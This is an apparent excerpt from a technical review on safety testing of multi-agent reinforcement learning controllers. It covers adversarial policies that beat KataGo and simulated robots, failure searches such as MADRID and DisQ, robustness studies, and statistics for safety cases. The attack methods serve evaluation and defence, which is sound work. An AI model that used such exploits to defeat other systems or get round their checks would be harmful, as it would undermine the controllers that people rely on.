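Many of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched the light on for a cat, after acknowledging in its reasoning that the choice was arbitrary, and GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, which gives Bob no information.

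Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe answer. Among newer models, more reasoning led Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to remove the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. So developers can't assume that a more capable model will coordinate better.

Hayler and colleagues added a short instruction to avoid any signal or role that could just as well be reversed, and the models then removed the wall consistently. Failures became less common in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The instruction also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a convention as they played. When the models wrote whole programs instead of choosing one action at a time, the instruction helped in only two games.

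These programs often failed when paired with programs from other runs or other models. That seems to conflict with *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, in which programs by different agents stayed compatible. But Hayler and colleagues used older models for this part, and most of their games isolate a particular way coordination can fail.

The programs often relied on alphabetical order, pairing "cat" with the first signal because it comes before "dog". In another game, with options named by letters and numbers, this approach worked almost perfectly and beat the cautious strategy that traditional methods produce. But the pairing depends on the wording. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat), so an agent reading German instructions would reverse it. A cross-play test of language-model agents should therefore vary the wording and language of the instructions as well as the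 partner.

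## Searching for opponents and situations that cause failure

Tests with held-out partners measure a controller's average performance across the partners that evaluators happened to choose, and this average can hide a total failure. Suppose a controller always loses to a strategy that appears in one of every 100,000 ordinary games. An evaluator who runs 10,000 games has a 90% chance of never seeing that strategy, but an opponent that has learned it can use it to win every game.

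Evaluators can look for such failures instead of waiting for them. With a frozen copy of the controller, they can train an opponent against it. If they also control where each run starts and have other policies for comparison, they can search for situations that the controller handles badly. If they can read the values inside the agents' networks, they can use the agents' predictions to decide what to test.

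### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, the *exploitability* of a policy $\pi$ is how much the best possible opponent gains from the policy's mistakes:

$$E(\pi) = \max_{\alpha} J_\alpha(\alpha, \pi) - v$$

Here $J_\alpha(\alpha, \pi)$ is the expected return of opponent $\alpha$ against $\pi$, and $v$ is what the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so nobody can compute the maximum exactly. An evaluator can train one opponent $\hat\alpha$ and measure how well it does, which gives only a lower bound:

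$$J_\alpha(\hat\alpha, \pi) - v \;\le\; E(\pi)$$

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. The best reply is to always play paper, which earns $0.5 - 0.25 = 0.25$ per game, so the player's exploitability is 0.25. If the attacker's training gets stuck on rock, the attacker earns $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ and the evaluator measures no weakness. A failed attack may therefore only mean that the search was poor, even though a successful one proves that a weakness exists.

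### Winning without standing up

Training an opponent against a frozen controller is easier than training agents together, because the controller never changes. The opponent can use any ordinary single-agent algorithm, as an agent in fictitious self-play does against a stored copy. It only needs to observe the controller's behavior and doesn't need access to its internals.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents against simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and reach a finish line. The ordinary blocker won 47% of games. An *adversarial policy*, a blocker trained to make this particular runner fail, won 86% after less than 3% as many training steps as the runner had taken. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and observing these positions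 caused the runner's network to produce bad movements.

To check this explanation, the researchers fixed the runner's information about its opponent at a typical starting position, so the runner could no longer see what the blocker was doing. The runner then beat the adversarial policy in 99% of games, but its losses against the ordinary blocker rose from 47% to 78%.

The blocker's odd behaviour was not enough to cause the failure. Opponents that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1% of these games. The runner would easily have passed a test against opponents that behaved strangely but weren't trying to beat it.

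The attack did not always work. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, the adversarial policy knelt in the centre of the ring. It beat one robot in 88% of games but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. All these robots were fairly weak, so it was unclear whether a much stronger player would have the same kind of flaw.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program far stronger than any human. It searches possible continuations before each move, and it plays better the more positions it searches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but they could not read its weights. This was somewhat more access than Gleave and colleagues had given theirs. An untrained attacker would lose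 every game and learn little, so the attackers started against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they improved.

The first attacker learned to make KataGo pass too early. The game ends when both players pass, and the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo used. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

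The researchers repeated the attack against the patched version of KataGo and found a different weakness. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which it plays well above human strength. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a fast home computer.

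The attacker loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting one weakness rather than by being the stronger player overall. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used its strategy without a computer's help, winning more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

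Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had used these weaknesses. A long record of ordinary use may therefore fail to reveal a system's weaknesses. Self-play, which is not generally guaranteed to converge outside idealised cases, had also missed these weaknesses.

### Three defences, and new attacks on each

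KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a patched version, and its win rate recovered to 47% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. It used a slightly different form of the same attack.

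Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at later stages and tried two more. One was nine rounds of alternating attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, in case the type of network was to blame. New attackers beat all three:

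| Defence | New attack | Positions searched by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, continued from the same series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

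Most of these attacks were variations on the ring. The exception was the gift attack, which sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker in the fourth row won only 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions, and further training did not help it. But an evaluator who stopped there would have drawn the wrong conclusion, since the attacker in the third row won 42% of games against the same program searching sixteen times as many positions.

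A failed attack can also make a system look more robust than it is. In three of the nine rounds, the attacker did badly against the latest defended version, but the final attacker later beat all of those versions, even at high levels of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck in training.

These results cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, and Go is in some ways an easy setting for a defender. Each side has a limited set of legal moves, and the defender has no teammates to work with. But the attackers could play as many games as they liked against an exact copy of the program. A self-driving car's developer can give an evaluator that access, but someone on the road might not have it.

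### Attacking a controller that is supposed to cooperate

An opponent trained to minimise the controller's score on a road or in a shared kitchen tends to find the obvious strategy of blocking the way. No controller can deliver soup if its partner always stands in front of the plates, so the developer learns nothing about the controller from the failure.

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, rule out this kind of sabotage with a constraint. The attacker must be *rational*, meaning that its policy is a best response to at least one partner it could have had:

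$$\min_{\alpha}\; J_\pi(\pi, \alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha \in \text{BR}(\pi') \text{ for some } \pi'$$

The method enforces this by rewarding the attacker only for scoring well with a partner called a manipulator, never for causing harm. The manipulator learns to play so that strategies that work well with it work badly with the controller under test. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator.

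In a cramped Overcooked kitchen, a self-play agent scored 240 when paired with itself and 4.6 when paired with the partner this method found. The agent relied on both cooks moving clockwise, and the partner moved anticlockwise. Moving anticlockwise is a reasonable way to play, so this is a real fault in the agent. Carroll and colleagues had found a similar dependence on direction by pairing agents with a model of human play, whereas this search used no human data.

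Different attacks can still give different results for the same controller. Lauffer and colleagues used a small game in which two agents score by collecting coins of the same colour, without seeing each other's positions. A self-play agent that scored 0.98 in training scored 0.96 against one rational attacker, so it seemed robust. A second attacker lowered its score to 0.16 by searching for partners with which the self-play agent did badly and some other agent did well, rather than simply for a low score.

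The rationality constraint works for finding coordination faults, but a safety claim about deliberate attacks also needs tests against saboteurs. Someone who wants to stop a delivery robot has no reason to be a good partner to anyone. In those tests, evaluators could drop the constraint and score only harms the controller could have avoided, such as the robot driving into a person who blocks it.

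### MADRID's archive of bad situations

A controller may also fail against a familiar opponent because of the agents' positions. In *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024) built MADRID, a method that searches for such situations. They applied it to TiZero, which plays a simulated eleven-a-side football game and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster.

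A search for situations in which TiZero concedes goals would mostly produce hopeless ones, such as an opponent alone in front of an empty goal. MADRID looks instead for situations in which another team would have done better. This is the idea of *regret*, the difference between the best possible result and the actual one. Nobody knows the best possible play in football, so MADRID uses a reference policy $\pi_R$ in its place:

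$$\text{regret}(\theta) \approx V^\theta(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\pi_T$ is TiZero and $\theta$ is the starting positions of the ball and the 20 outfield players. $V^\theta(\pi_A, \pi_B)$ is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if the second team scores and 0 if neither scores within 128 steps (a short part of a full match). If the reference team scores against TiZero from some starting arrangement, and TiZero does not score against itself from the same one, the regret is 1.

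To get variety, MADRID stores its findings in a grid. It divides the pitch into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps a separate grid for each of 51 reference policies, which makes 8,160 places to fill. The reference policies were 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and three simple bots that come with the game. The search then repeats a short cycle:

1. Pick a stored situation and its reference policy.
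2. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Play the new situation four times with each team and average the regret.
4. Find the cell for the ball's new position. Store the new situation there if the cell is empty or holds one with lower regret.

Without the grid, the search could return thousands of versions of the same bad goal kick. The grid keeps a situation that causes only a moderate failure if nothing is stored yet for that part of the pitch, and the search can then use it as a starting point for finding worse failures. A version of the search that kept the grid but drew every situation at random, instead of building on earlier ones, fell behind as the search went on. Purely random situations gave slightly negative regret on average because TiZero is generally better than all of the reference policies.

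In the situations MADRID collected, the reference team scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst ones and identified specific mistakes, which are more useful to a developer than a win rate. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its players always sprint, and three of its defenders failed to stop an opponent who walked past them with the ball.

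The search can place players anywhere, however, so some situations in the grid may never occur in a real match, and the 70% does not estimate how often TiZero fails. The search also keeps the highest of many noisy scores, some of which will be high by chance. A reference team whose true scoring rate from a position is one in four will score in at least three of four trials about 5% of the time, and the search runs a great many trials. Developers should replay every stored situation many times before counting it as a failure.

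The choice of reference policies also limits what MADRID can find. Most of them came from TiZero's own training run, so a mistake that TiZero has always made, and that the bots also make, would produce no regret. A traffic developer could add a rule-based driver or a model of human driving with little work, since a reference policy only needs to be better than the tested policy in some situations. In most shared spaces, the grid would also need axes other than ball position, such as the gap between two cars and their difference in speed.

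### Agents that disagree about what will happen

Each MADRID trial takes several simulated games. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes DisQ, a method that picks promising situations before running anything. DisQ applies to cooperative agents trained by Q-learning, in which each agent's network uses its observation $o_i$ to estimate the return $Q_i(o_i, a)$ that will follow each action $a$.

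Agents that share a reward will all receive the same return, so their highest estimates should roughly agree. If one agent expects 100 and another expects 20, at least one of them is wrong about what is going to happen. DisQ adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| \max_a Q_i(o_i, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, a) \right|$$

If three agents have Q-values of 100, 90 and 20, the pairwise differences add up to $D = 10 + 80 + 70 = 160$. A state has a *Q-value gap* if $D$ is above a threshold, which Gross and colleagues set at the 90th percentile of $D$ over 25 starting states. DisQ therefore selects about one state in ten for testing. Because the threshold is based on only 25 states, the actual share can range from about 4% to 25%.

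Some of the environments have no crash or other event that ends a run badly, so the researchers defined failure by the return. To describe how reliable the agents were, they counted a run as a failure if its return was more than two standard deviations below the mean. By this criterion, no set of agents failed more than 5.6% of the time. To compare search methods, they instead set the threshold at the 5th percentile of returns from random testing. Random testing therefore finds failures in about 5% of runs by construction, and a good search should find them more often.

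These thresholds are fine for comparing searches, but neither is a safety limit. The percentile rule would count the worst 5% of even a perfect controller's runs as failures. The method also allows a fixed failure criterion, such as a collision, and a developer with a real system would use one instead.

Gross and colleagues tested agents in four environments. In Simple Spread, agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent knows the target and the other has to walk to it. In Coin Collector, they gather coins on a grid, and in Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals it. Each method had a budget of 1,000 episodes, repeated 25 times. Besides random starting states, the researchers tried a *genetic search*, which takes the two worst starting states found so far, mixes them and makes small changes. The table gives the share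 of executed tests that failed, for pairs of agents with separately trained networks:

| Environment | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Simple Spread | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Coin Collector | 5.6% | 5.2% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

DisQ helped a great deal in the first two environments but not at all in the others, where the starting positions have little influence on how the episode ends. The results were less consistent when all the agents shared one network. DisQ now helped in Coin Collector, but in Simple Spread with three agents, adding it reduced the failures found from 5.0% to 3.4% for random testing and from 20.7% to 5.9% for genetic search.

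The main benefit of DisQ is fewer simulations. In Speaker Listener, genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. Genetic search without DisQ found 2,691 but ran all 25,000 episodes. DisQ is therefore most useful when each test is expensive, as with real drones. If simulations take little time and compute, a developer may do better to run every episode without DisQ.

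DisQ also misses most failures, because it checks only the starting state. When agents had separate networks, 22% of Simple Spread failures had a gap at the start, 60% developed one later in the episode and 18% never had one. When agents shared a network, 74% of failures never had one. Monitoring for gaps during the episode would catch more failures among agents with separate networks, but the developer would have to run the episode. For agents with a shared network, gaps during the episode were no more common in failures than in successes.

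DisQ needs a separate value estimate from each agent for each of its actions. PPO, which Cornelisse and colleagues used to train their simulated drivers, does not produce these estimates. The estimates also have to be good. DisQ often did worse than ordinary genetic search on agents with little training.

A low return can result from poor coordination or from one agent acting badly on its own, and the return alone isn't enough to tell which happened or which agent made the mistake. Gross and colleagues checked this by counting collisions in Simple Spread. With separate networks, agents collided in 48% of failed episodes and 22% of the others, so many failures did involve coordination, but about half of the failed episodes had no collisions.

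Agreement between agents' expected returns is not evidence of safety. If one driver has learned to keep left and another to keep right, each expects a return of 1, so the gap between their estimates is zero, yet they crash. DisQ looks for weak spots in a team that trained together, so developers still need cross-play to find clashes between teams.

### Noise, faults and recovery

Nobody has to attack a team for its sensors to fail or one of its members to malfunction. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how teams cope with this on a large scale. They separate two properties that researchers often treat as one. *Robustness* is how well a team performs while a disturbance $u$ continues. *Resilience* is how well it performs from the disturbed state $s_u$ once the disturbance has stopped at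 time $t_u$:

$$J^{\text{robust}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi, u}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J^{\text{resilience}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=t_u}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

A drone that flies steadily in a constant wind is robust. If a gust flips it over and it rights itself, it is resilient. A policy can have either property without the other. A policy that has practised many starting positions may recover well but still fly badly under constant noise, and one that copes with noise may never have learned to right itself.

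The study used 13 disturbances, of which six corrupt what agents observe, six corrupt what they do, and one changes the physics, for example the mass of an object. Each set of six applies random noise, a greedy worst-case attack and an attack learned by training in two ways, either slightly to all agents or strongly to one. The tasks were simulations, based on real robots or real data, of robot hands, groups of quadrotors, traffic signals and voltage control in power grids.

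Li and colleagues trained teams on 18 tasks with 34 configurations of the learning algorithm and five random seeds each. They evaluated every team once without disturbance, 13 times for robustness and 13 times for resilience, which makes $18 \times 34 \times 5 \times 27 = 82{,}620$ experiments.

Teams that performed better in normal conditions also tended to cope better with mild disturbances. This relationship weakened as the disturbances became more severe, so a high score in normal conditions is a poor guide to how a team behaves under severe disturbances.

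Robustness to one kind of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. A team that tolerates errors in its actions may fail when its sensors are noisy, and a team that tolerates a little noise in every agent may fail when one agent becomes very unreliable. Li and colleagues describe the different kinds as uncorrelated, but their statistical test shows that correlations between kinds are lower than correlations within a kind, not that they are zero. Either way, a developer should test each kind separately, on single agents as well as on the whole team.

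The choice of algorithm mattered less overall than these differences. MADDPG handled disturbed actions better, probably because it adds noise to its own actions throughout training, while MAPPO and HAPPO handled disturbed observations better. Some standard practices, including having all agents share one network, did harm on average, though a further analysis favoured sharing for similar agents.

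With the best settings for each task, robustness rose by 35% and resilience by 60%. These gains are probably too optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings using the same measures they reported, and their rule for stopping training also selected the saved version with the best combined score. Choosing the settings on some disturbances and reporting results on others would give a fairer estimate.

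### Does retraining on failures generalise?

Training a system on a failure found by search usually fixes that particular failure and takes little computation. Over the nine rounds of Go retraining, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Each new version beat the attacker it had just practised against, and nearly always beat all the earlier attackers too, but the next attacker could still defeat it. FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked, wrote in *Beyond the Board* (2024) that the robustness "does not transfer to unseen adversaries".

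Attacking a retrained system again can help show what the retraining fixed. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that lay on the ground, then repeated the attack. They found another winning blocker, but this one had to physically get in the runner's way. The retraining seems to have removed the first weakness and left a more ordinary one. In Go, by contrast, the new attackers mostly still used the ring but changed its size, its place on the board or the stones inside it. A human amateur who understands one ring can defend against all of them. KataGo seems to have learned the examples but not the general rule, and adding more examples of the same kind may be a slow way to teach that rule.

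Other experiments give better results under easier conditions. In Lauffer and colleagues' coin game, an agent trained against a rational attacker scored 0.72 against the second kind of attack, which had reduced the self-play agent's score to 0.16. The two attacks have different objectives, so this is some evidence that the training generalises, though the game is very small.

*Keep on Going* (2025) describes humanoid robot controllers trained against a learned attacker that disturbs the robot in the states where it is most vulnerable. Random disturbances significantly lowered the success rate of a controller trained without the attacker but had no effect on one trained with it. The attacker's disturbances and the random ones stayed within the same range, so the result applies to disturbances of a known kind and size. The attacker also acts on the robot directly and is not another agent with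 its own goals.

*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) reports that success on a physical robot under changed scenes rose from 0% to 85%. The controllers are programs written by an AI agent, not networks trained by reinforcement learning. A second agent reads the program and proposes scene changes that might break it, which are then used for practice. Reading the code may help because a fault in a program can be fixed with a general rule, whereas a network only receives more examples. The second agent still needs guidelines for what to propose, and it can propose only what the simulator can build.

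Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on its mistakes to future work. This would make a good test because the mistakes are grouped into named types. A developer could retrain TiZero on half of the offside situations, then test it on the other half and on the own-goal situations, which were not part of the retraining.

### Keeping attacks back for the final test

Developers who train on every failure they find have none left for testing, so they need to hold some back. Splitting MADRID's situations at random would put nearly identical ones in both the training and test sets, because the search makes new situations by slightly changing old ones. A controller could then pass the test by memorizing situations from training. Holding out a whole type of failure, such as everything involving offside, avoids this, as would holding out a whole kind of opponent for the racing drones.

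For the final test, developers should hold back the attack method and enough computing time to run it again on the finished controller. Storing old attackers is not enough, because an attacker trained against last year's controller is a fixed opponent that even a narrow defence can stop. After training on practice positions, KataGo defeated the original ring attacker almost completely but still had the weakness, so a test that used only this attacker would have passed the program.

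Tseng and colleagues did something close to this. Besides the attackers from their nine rounds, they separately trained others that started from a different point and had no access to the intermediate defended versions. One of these learned a ring attack of its own and achieved the 81% win rate at 512 positions per move. Training it took less than 5% of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

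For a drone or a car, a separate team could do this work, as in the verification plans that Imrie and colleagues keep from developers. The team would agree in advance on a failure criterion, a computing budget and several search methods, and would begin searching only after the developers had frozen the controller. It would run each method more than once in case one run gets stuck. If no search finds a failure, the team should publish how much computation it used and how the attackers' success changed during the search, because an attacker that was still improving when the budget ran out might have caused a failure with more computation.

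When the team finds a failure, the developers should fix it. But the attacks that exposed it then become training material, so the repaired controller needs a final test with new attacks.

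## Turning test results into a safety case

The final test of a frozen controller produces a count, such as zero collisions in 500 runs. To use that count in a safety case, developers have to work out how high the true failure rate could still be and explain why future runs should resemble the tested ones.

### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a controller fails in each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. A controller that fails 10% of the time has a 59% chance of completing five runs without a failure, so five such runs are weak evidence that the failure rate is below 10%.

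To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves open, evaluators usually look for the $p$ at which such a record would come up only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper limit. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, and it works for large $n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
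|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The league-trained racing drone finished all five of its duels with the human champion. A drone that fails to finish 45% of such duels could have the same record. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 duels without a failure.

The limit differs from the chance that the next run will fail. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which considers when to let software agents act without human approval, gives an example in which ten clean runs do not rule out failure rates of up to 26%. Someone who initially treated all rates as equally likely would put the chance of failure on the eleventh run at 1 in 12, or 8.3%. The same paper points out that even a low failure rate per action makes a failure likely over many actions. At a rate of 0.5% per action, the chance of at least one failure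 in 1,000 actions is 99.3%.

If $k$ of the $n$ runs fail, the upper limit is the $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would come up only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j}\, p^{\,j} (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

Under the Clopper–Pearson limit, each failure raises the number of test runs needed to show that the failure rate is below a given threshold. *CORE-RL* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating reinforcement learning policies, calculates that 45 episodes without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence. By the same formula, 77 episodes are needed if one fails and 105 if two fail.

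Evaluators should fix the number of runs beforehand or use a sequential test, which allows repeated checks. If they instead keep adding runs until the limit falls below the target, they will sometimes pass a bad controller by luck. If the developers repair the controller after a failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier runs tested a different policy.

Comparing two policies also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning-based robots, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% success rate requires about 356 independent trials of each policy.

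### Twelve results from four races

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. In a drone race they often aren't, because one collision can end two flights. Geles and colleagues list one result per pilot per race, so the four races in which three drones flew against the champion appear as twelve drone results.

If results come in groups of $m$, and any two results from the same group have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ results are worth only

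$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $m = 3$, the twelve results are worth twelve if $\rho = 0$, six if $\rho = 0.5$ and four if $\rho = 1$. Had all twelve been clean, the upper limit on the failure rate would have been 22% in the first case and 53% in the last.

Evaluators can't estimate $\rho$ from a record without failures, because every result in it is the same. The cautious choice is to count each race once. The league-trained drone's 44 real results with other drones or the champion come from 18 races, so they count as 18 results.

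Simulated results have the same problem on a larger scale, because the 64,000 simulated races used each line-up 64 times. If results from the same line-up had a correlation of only 0.1, the races would give about as much information as 8,800 independent ones. The races also included only four league-trained policies, and that number matters most for a claim about league training in general rather than about one policy.

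*Physical AI* warns that robot trials can be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator, or because they run continuously. For example, a badly calibrated camera would affect every flight that day, so it helps to spread the trials over several days and sets of equipment.

Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent trials either. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares AI companies' published safety evaluations. An Anthropic evaluation gave the model 30 attempts at each challenge, and a Google evaluation of Gemini gave 5 to 30. Neither the number of challenges nor the number of attempts can simply be used as $n$ in the formula.

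### What counts as a failure

The drone finished all five duels but touched the champion's drone in one of them, so its failure rate depends on the definition of failure:

| Failure criterion | Failures in five duels | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| The drone's race ends early | 0 | 45% |
| Any contact with the other drone | 1 | 66% |
| Contact that is the drone's fault | 0 or 1 | 45% or 66% |

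"Any contact" is the easiest criterion to apply, because nobody has to decide who caused the contact. Counting only at-fault contact is fairer to a controller that others run into, but the count depends on who assigns the blame, as it did in the audit of Gigaflow's collisions. A safety claim can use any contact as its criterion, with at-fault contact reported separately under a rule for assigning fault that was written before the test.

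Averages can hide failures too. The drones completed 91.67% of the distance in their races of three against the champion. Twelve flights would give that average if one ended at the start, or two ended halfway, and the rest finished. The vehicle in Imrie and colleagues' example must not spend more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, but the researchers compare this limit with the average over all missions. An average of 16 steps could include many missions with 30 or 40 unsafe steps. They could instead have counted each mission with more than 20 unsafe steps as a failure.

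Developers also need to record safety separately from success. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language, sorts runs into four groups according to whether the robot completed the task and whether it stayed safe. A run in which the robot knocks someone over but completes its delivery counts as "success, unsafe". A robot that never moves would be safe in every run but useless, so developers need to report the success rate alongside a low collision rate.

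### The limit applies only to the tested mix

A test with several kinds of partner measures a weighted average. If partner $q$ makes up a share $w_q$ of the runs, the measured failure rate is

$$\bar F = \sum_q w_q\, F(\pi, q, n)$$

where $n$ is again the size of the group. Suppose a car passes 3,000 simulated encounters without a collision, and 1% of them involve a driver who never gives way. The upper limit for the whole mix is 0.1%. But the car met the stubborn driver only 30 times, so for that driver alone the limit is 9.5%. If the car then moves to a city where many people drive like that, the 0.1% limit no longer applies.

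The same goes for scenarios that the test leaves out. No weighting of scenarios is right for attackers, because an attacker chooses whatever works. Failing to find an attack also doesn't set an upper limit on the risk.

Human supervision can also affect test results. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* notes that trials under human review measure the failure rate with a reviewer present, while the operator wants to know the rate without one. If a safety pilot takes over whenever two drones get close, the drones' clean record is partly due to the pilot. Evaluators should count each takeover as a failure, or replay the situation in simulation to find out what the drones would have done without the pilot.

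### From simulated races to real ones

Nearly all the large test counts come from simulators. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, point out that every simulation is a model and require developers to justify using it for each claim.

Domain randomisation can help a policy carry over from simulation to real hardware. Geles and colleagues changed the simulated drones' thrust, drag and inertia by up to 10% and their mass by up to 5%, and delayed their commands by up to 40 milliseconds. The policy then flew real drones without further training. This shows that the policy can cope with the real drones' physics, but not that its crash rate is the same as in simulation.

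The published results allow one comparison of crash-related figures between simulation and real flight. Among four copies of the policy, average completion was about 90% in simulation and 90.87% in real flights. The two figures are close, but the real one comes from only three races, in which the drones passed 229 of 252 gates. If two drones that finished had instead collided before the first gate, the real figure would have been 74%.

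A better check uses *matched trials*, in which evaluators fly a real race and then rebuild it in the simulator with the same starting positions, policies and number of drones. They should compare something that every race produces, such as the smallest distance between any two drones. If that distance averages 60 cm in simulation and 45 cm in reality, 30 races might be enough to reveal the difference. Comparing crash rates would take far more races, since 30 flights without a crash cannot rule out a crash rate as high as 9.5%.

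Matched trials therefore can't confirm a simulated crash rate of 1 in 1,000. They support the argument that the simulator reproduces how close the drones come to each other, and developers can then use the simulator for the many runs needed to estimate the crash rate. The argument is weakest for conditions that the matched trials leave out. For example, Geles and colleagues had no simulated version of the champion, so they couldn't recreate the races against him in simulation.

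### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

Imrie and colleagues propose AMLAS-RL, a method that sets out when developers should collect each piece of evidence for a safety case. It adapts an older method for supervised learning, in which developers assemble a fixed set of data. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data as it acts, so developers using AMLAS-RL prepare plans for training and testing instead.

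The method's running example has only one vehicle, so the last column of this table adds what several agents would require:

| Stage | What the stage produces | Multi-agent evidence that belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety scoping | Safety requirements for the learned controller | The kinds and numbers of other agents, and whether any may be hostile |
| 2. Safety requirements | Requirements that engineers can build to | The failure criterion, the rules on who gives way, and limits for each kind of partner |
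| 3. Data management | A training plan, an internal test plan and an independent verification plan | The training partners, the held-out partners and the attack methods kept for the final test |
| 4. Model learning | The trained policy, a development log and internal test results | How often each partner appeared in training, and cross-play between training runs |
| 5. Model verification | Results from the independent team | Failure rates with held-out partners and larger groups, and the results of searches for failures |
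| 6. Model deployment | Integration tests and a log of erroneous behaviour | Matched real and simulated trials, and encounters with unlisted kinds of partner |

If a controller fails verification, as in the example, the developers return to an earlier stage. The vehicle did badly when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise revising the training and test plans from stage 3. With several agents, if the controller failed against a held-out partner, the developers would return to the same stage to choose new training partners, and the verification team would then need a new held-out partner.

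The example also needs confidence limits. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, and it did so in 60.2% of the developers' 1,000 trials. The researchers treat the requirement as met, but the 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is just under 58%. A vehicle with a true success rate of 59% would score 60.2% or better in almost a quarter of 1,000-trial tests. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is above 60%, the vehicle would have needed about 626 successes.

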